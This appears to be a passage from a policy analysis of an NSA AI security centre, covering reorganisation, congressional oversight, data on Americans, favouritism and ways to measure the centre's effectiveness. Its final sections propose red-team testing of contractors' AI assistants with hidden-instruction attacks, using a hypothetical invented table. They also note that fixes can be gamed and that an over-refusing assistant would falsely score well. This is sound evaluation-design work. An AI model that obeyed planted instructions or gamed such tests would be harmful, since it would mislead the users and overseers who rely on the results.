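The AI mission center is a different body from the NSA centre, and the similar names will probably confuse people. According to Matishak, the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which contains the NSA centre, was unclear. On 19 November, NSA's website still listed the NSA centre as part of it.

Section 6504 limits what Rudd can do by requiring the centre to be inside the Collaboration Center. Moving the whole Collaboration Center into the cybersecurity organisation would still comply, but moving only the AI security staff into the AI organisation would require an amendment or a very generous reading of the statute. The easiest legal option for NSA would be to leave a small office under the old name and transfer most of its people, but this would also do the most harm.

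The reorganisation's purpose is also a concern. Rudd wants to get intelligence to battlefields faster, whereas the centre mostly serves people who buy and run AI systems. The centre could easily lose analysts to work that produces quicker results for military commanders. But a more independent cybersecurity chief might protect it better than the old directorate did.

NSA's recent record with such changes is poor. Current and former officials consider its 2016 merger of offence and defence a failure that added bureaucratic confusion. A later plan to consolidate offices, begun around the start of Trump's second term, never went ahead. Nakasone thinks the new overhaul is probably necessary, but says its success depends on how it is carried out. Matishak's sources said Rudd and his deputy knew it would "break things" and that they would have to adjust as they went.

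Companies should not have to find out for themselves what the reorganisation has broken. In January the intelligence committees could ask where the centre sits, how many filled posts it had before and after the change, and who now approves its guidance. If the new organisations are fully working by January, as planned, their chiefs will have about five months' experience before June, the earliest possible closure date.

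### Who checks the centre

The House and Senate intelligence committees can see the centre's secret budget and question its managers, but their attention is limited. One House committee staff member oversees NSA's work on signals intelligence, cybersecurity, microelectronics and AI, according to ExecutiveBiz (2026). He may have colleagues who help, but the centre, as a small advisory office, is unlikely to be his first priority.

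More reports may not solve this. Section 616 of S. 4615 would repeal reporting requirements that the Senate Intelligence Committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. Congress is less likely to repeal a requirement for a two-page annual statement of staff, spending and a few fixed measures than one for a long narrative, and a busy staff member could compare the statement with the previous year's.

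An inspector general can look at files that an agency would not offer to a committee. For example, NSA's inspector general could check whether the agency's hackers had used a flaw from a model that a company lent for testing. Section 710 of the Senate bill would instead have NSA's director evaluate whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is adequate for AI. Because NSA has an interest in keeping flaws secret, an inspector general should review that evaluation before it goes to Congress.

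Employees may know about abuses that no inspector has thought to look for. Section 306 would require inspectors general to give security guidance within seven days to a whistleblower who plans to contact the intelligence committees. The employee could then report a misused model without accidentally disclosing secrets. The deadline is useful, but Senator Wyden objected that the bill weakened other whistleblower protections.

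Independent civil-liberties review is weaker. NSA created a civil-liberties office in 2014, but its head answers to the director. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is independent, but its remit is counterterrorism, which excludes most of the centre's work. The board also lost its quorum in January 2025, when the president removed three members. To get outside review of the centre, Congress would have to widen the board's remit and ensure it has enough members, or give the job to another body.

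### Citizens' data and favoured companies

The centre can acquire data about Americans without intercepting anything. If a developer reports 3,000 suspicious accounts, some may belong to ordinary students, whose questions could reveal illnesses, debts or political views. Presidential orders and procedures approved by the attorney general limit what NSA may keep about Americans. Section 602 of S. 4615 would put into law the requirement that agencies have procedures for "unmasking", which means revealing an American's identity concealed in an intelligence report.

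Those general rules leave room for stricter ones. The developer could remove names and irrelevant conversations before sending records to the centre. The centre could delete records within 30 days of clearing an account and let its staff search the rest only for attacks on AI systems. An annual count of Americans whose records the centre had received, and of those whose records it still held, would let committees see whether the collection was growing.

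Favouritism is harder to detect, because a small centre has to choose which companies to work with. In 2024, Walter told The Washington Times that her team was forming a smaller number of partnerships with key AI companies. Even if no one acts corruptly, partners may hear about attacks early, influence guidance before rivals see it, and mention the relationship when selling to the government.

The centre could publish its criteria and the names of its partners, and give any company it turns down a written reason. An intelligence agency can evidently disclose some names, since ExecutiveBiz reported that the CIA's new corporate partnerships office had already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The centre should also run the same tests on competing products and give every affected vendor the same number of days to comment on draft guidance.

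Individual conflicts of interest need separate rules. An employee who returns from a fellowship at an AI developer should not assess that developer's models, or a rival's, for two years. Section 615 of the Senate bill would bar intelligence employees and cleared contractors, during their service and for two years afterwards, from prediction markets that concern nonpublic information they had access to through their work. Without such a ban, a tester who knows that a model has failed could bet that its release will be delayed. Clear rules would help companies too, because Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities in Congress will investigate AI companies' conduct over the previous two years.

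### What audits say about counting

Cyber agencies tend to count activity. The Collaboration Center grew from 10 partners to more than 100 in its first year, according to ExecutiveGov, and The Washington Times later put the total at over 1,000 companies. These figures measure companies' willingness to sign up, not whether any of them became harder to attack.

CISA's review of 2025 has the same weakness on a larger scale. ThreatBeat relays CISA's claims of more than 1,600 publications, 30,000 incidents triaged and 2.62 billion malicious connections blocked. An agency could raise its publication count by splitting each publication in two. HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review* quotes CISA as acknowledging that it also changes its goals every year. That may be sensible management, but it makes progress hard to track.

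Independent audits have been more informative. In 2020 the Homeland Security inspector general examined CISA's system for automatically sharing signs of cyberattacks. The audit found that the number of participants and the volume of shared information had grown since 2016, but that CISA had made little progress on the information's quality. A second audit in 2024 found that the volume had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. Volume was therefore a poor measure of whether the system protected anyone.

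Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2019 that a National Cyber Security Centre tool had helped block 54.5 million fake e-mails in a year. That number depends on how many such e-mails criminals send. The office also reported that Britain's share of the world's phishing had fallen from 5.3 to 2.2 percent in two years. The share is a more useful measure because it allows for a general rise in attacks, though it would also fall if criminals moved to other countries.

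Incident counts need similar care. HSToday's *UK Cyber Threat Landscape 2025* reports a 50 percent increase in highly significant incidents handled by the same British centre. Attackers may have become more active, victims may have reported more incidents, or defences may have got worse. An AI security centre that tried to keep its incident count low would have a reason to discourage reports.

### Measures for an AI security centre

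Speed is the easiest result to check. The centre could measure the time from the first public description of an attack, or the first known incident, to the publication of advice that an engineer can apply. For example, the NSA took about two years to publish advice on the web-poisoning attacks described in 2023. A manager could shorten the measured time by choosing a late starting date or by publishing a vague warning within days. Someone outside the centre should therefore set the starting date, and the measurement should end only when a few ordinary users have applied the advice. The centre should publish its slowest time as well as the median.

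The number of flaws found and fixed is easy to inflate. Testers can report 50 prompts that exploit one weakness as 50 flaws, or choose old models that almost anything will break. Vendors can claim to have fixed a flaw when they have only blocked the prompt's exact wording. A better measure would be the share of confirmed weaknesses that a different tester can still exploit with new variations 90 days after the centre reports them. This would take more work, but it would show whether the fixes had made anyone safer.

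The centre should measure how well the test-bed serves researchers by counting completed projects. Counting accounts would encourage it to admit hundreds of people and give each a few minutes of computing. It should also publish how many applicants it refused, how long publication review took and how many papers came out with passages removed. The share of researchers who had never worked with NSA would show whether the test-bed was reaching new people.

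The best way to measure duplication is to ask the users. The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) also shares threat information with defence contractors, and reported 26 analyst meetings and outreach sessions with individual companies and 14 briefings for other organisations. In November 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to stop foreign states and criminals from compromising American AI. The centre could ask 50 contractors which warnings they had received more than once and which they had never received. Agencies could hide duplicates by putting several logos on one document, so the survey should ask about the work each request caused. Some overlap is worth keeping, so the target should not be zero.

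### Testing guidance on real users

The most convincing measure is whether attacks on users' systems succeed less often after the users follow the guidance. To test this, the centre could look for volunteers among the contractors that use NSA's free security services.

Suppose 40 contractors use AI assistants to search their documents (the figures here are invented). The centre chooses 20 by lot to get its guidance and some help immediately, while the other 20 wait six months. Before the guidance goes out, an independent team tries 50 hidden-instruction attacks on each contractor's assistant, or 1,000 per group. It repeats the test just before the second group gets the guidance.

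| Group | Attacks that succeed before | Attacks that succeed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance immediately | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | Down 15 points |
| Guidance after six months | 230 of 1,000 (23%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | Down 5 points |

Companies that received the guidance saw a fall of 15 percentage points, but the waiting companies improved by 5 points without the centre's help, perhaps because vendors updated their models. The best estimate of the guidance's effect is therefore 10 points. Without the waiting group for comparison, the centre would attribute all 15 points to its guidance.

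Attacks on the same company tend to succeed or fail together, so the result is less certain than it would be with 2,000 independent attacks per round. If the changes at individual companies had a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95 percent range for the effect would run from about 2 to 18 points. With only ten companies in each group, the range would include zero.

Companies could still do well by preparing for the test, so the testers should add a second set of attacks that the guidance does not describe. If those attacks succeeded nearly as often in the first group as in the second, say 21 percent of the time against 22 percent, the companies would mostly have learned to stop the examples in the document. An assistant that refused every question would score perfectly, so the testers also need to check that it answers ordinary questions.

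The centre should not run this test on its own guidance, because its managers would want the guidance to succeed. An inspector general or an outside laboratory could choose the attacks and report the results. NSA published a review of its cybersecurity work for 2024. Later editions could include these results and the centre's other measures, with definitions unchanged for at least three years. If a director then proposed closing the centre, the committees could compare claims about its effectiveness with independently collected figures.
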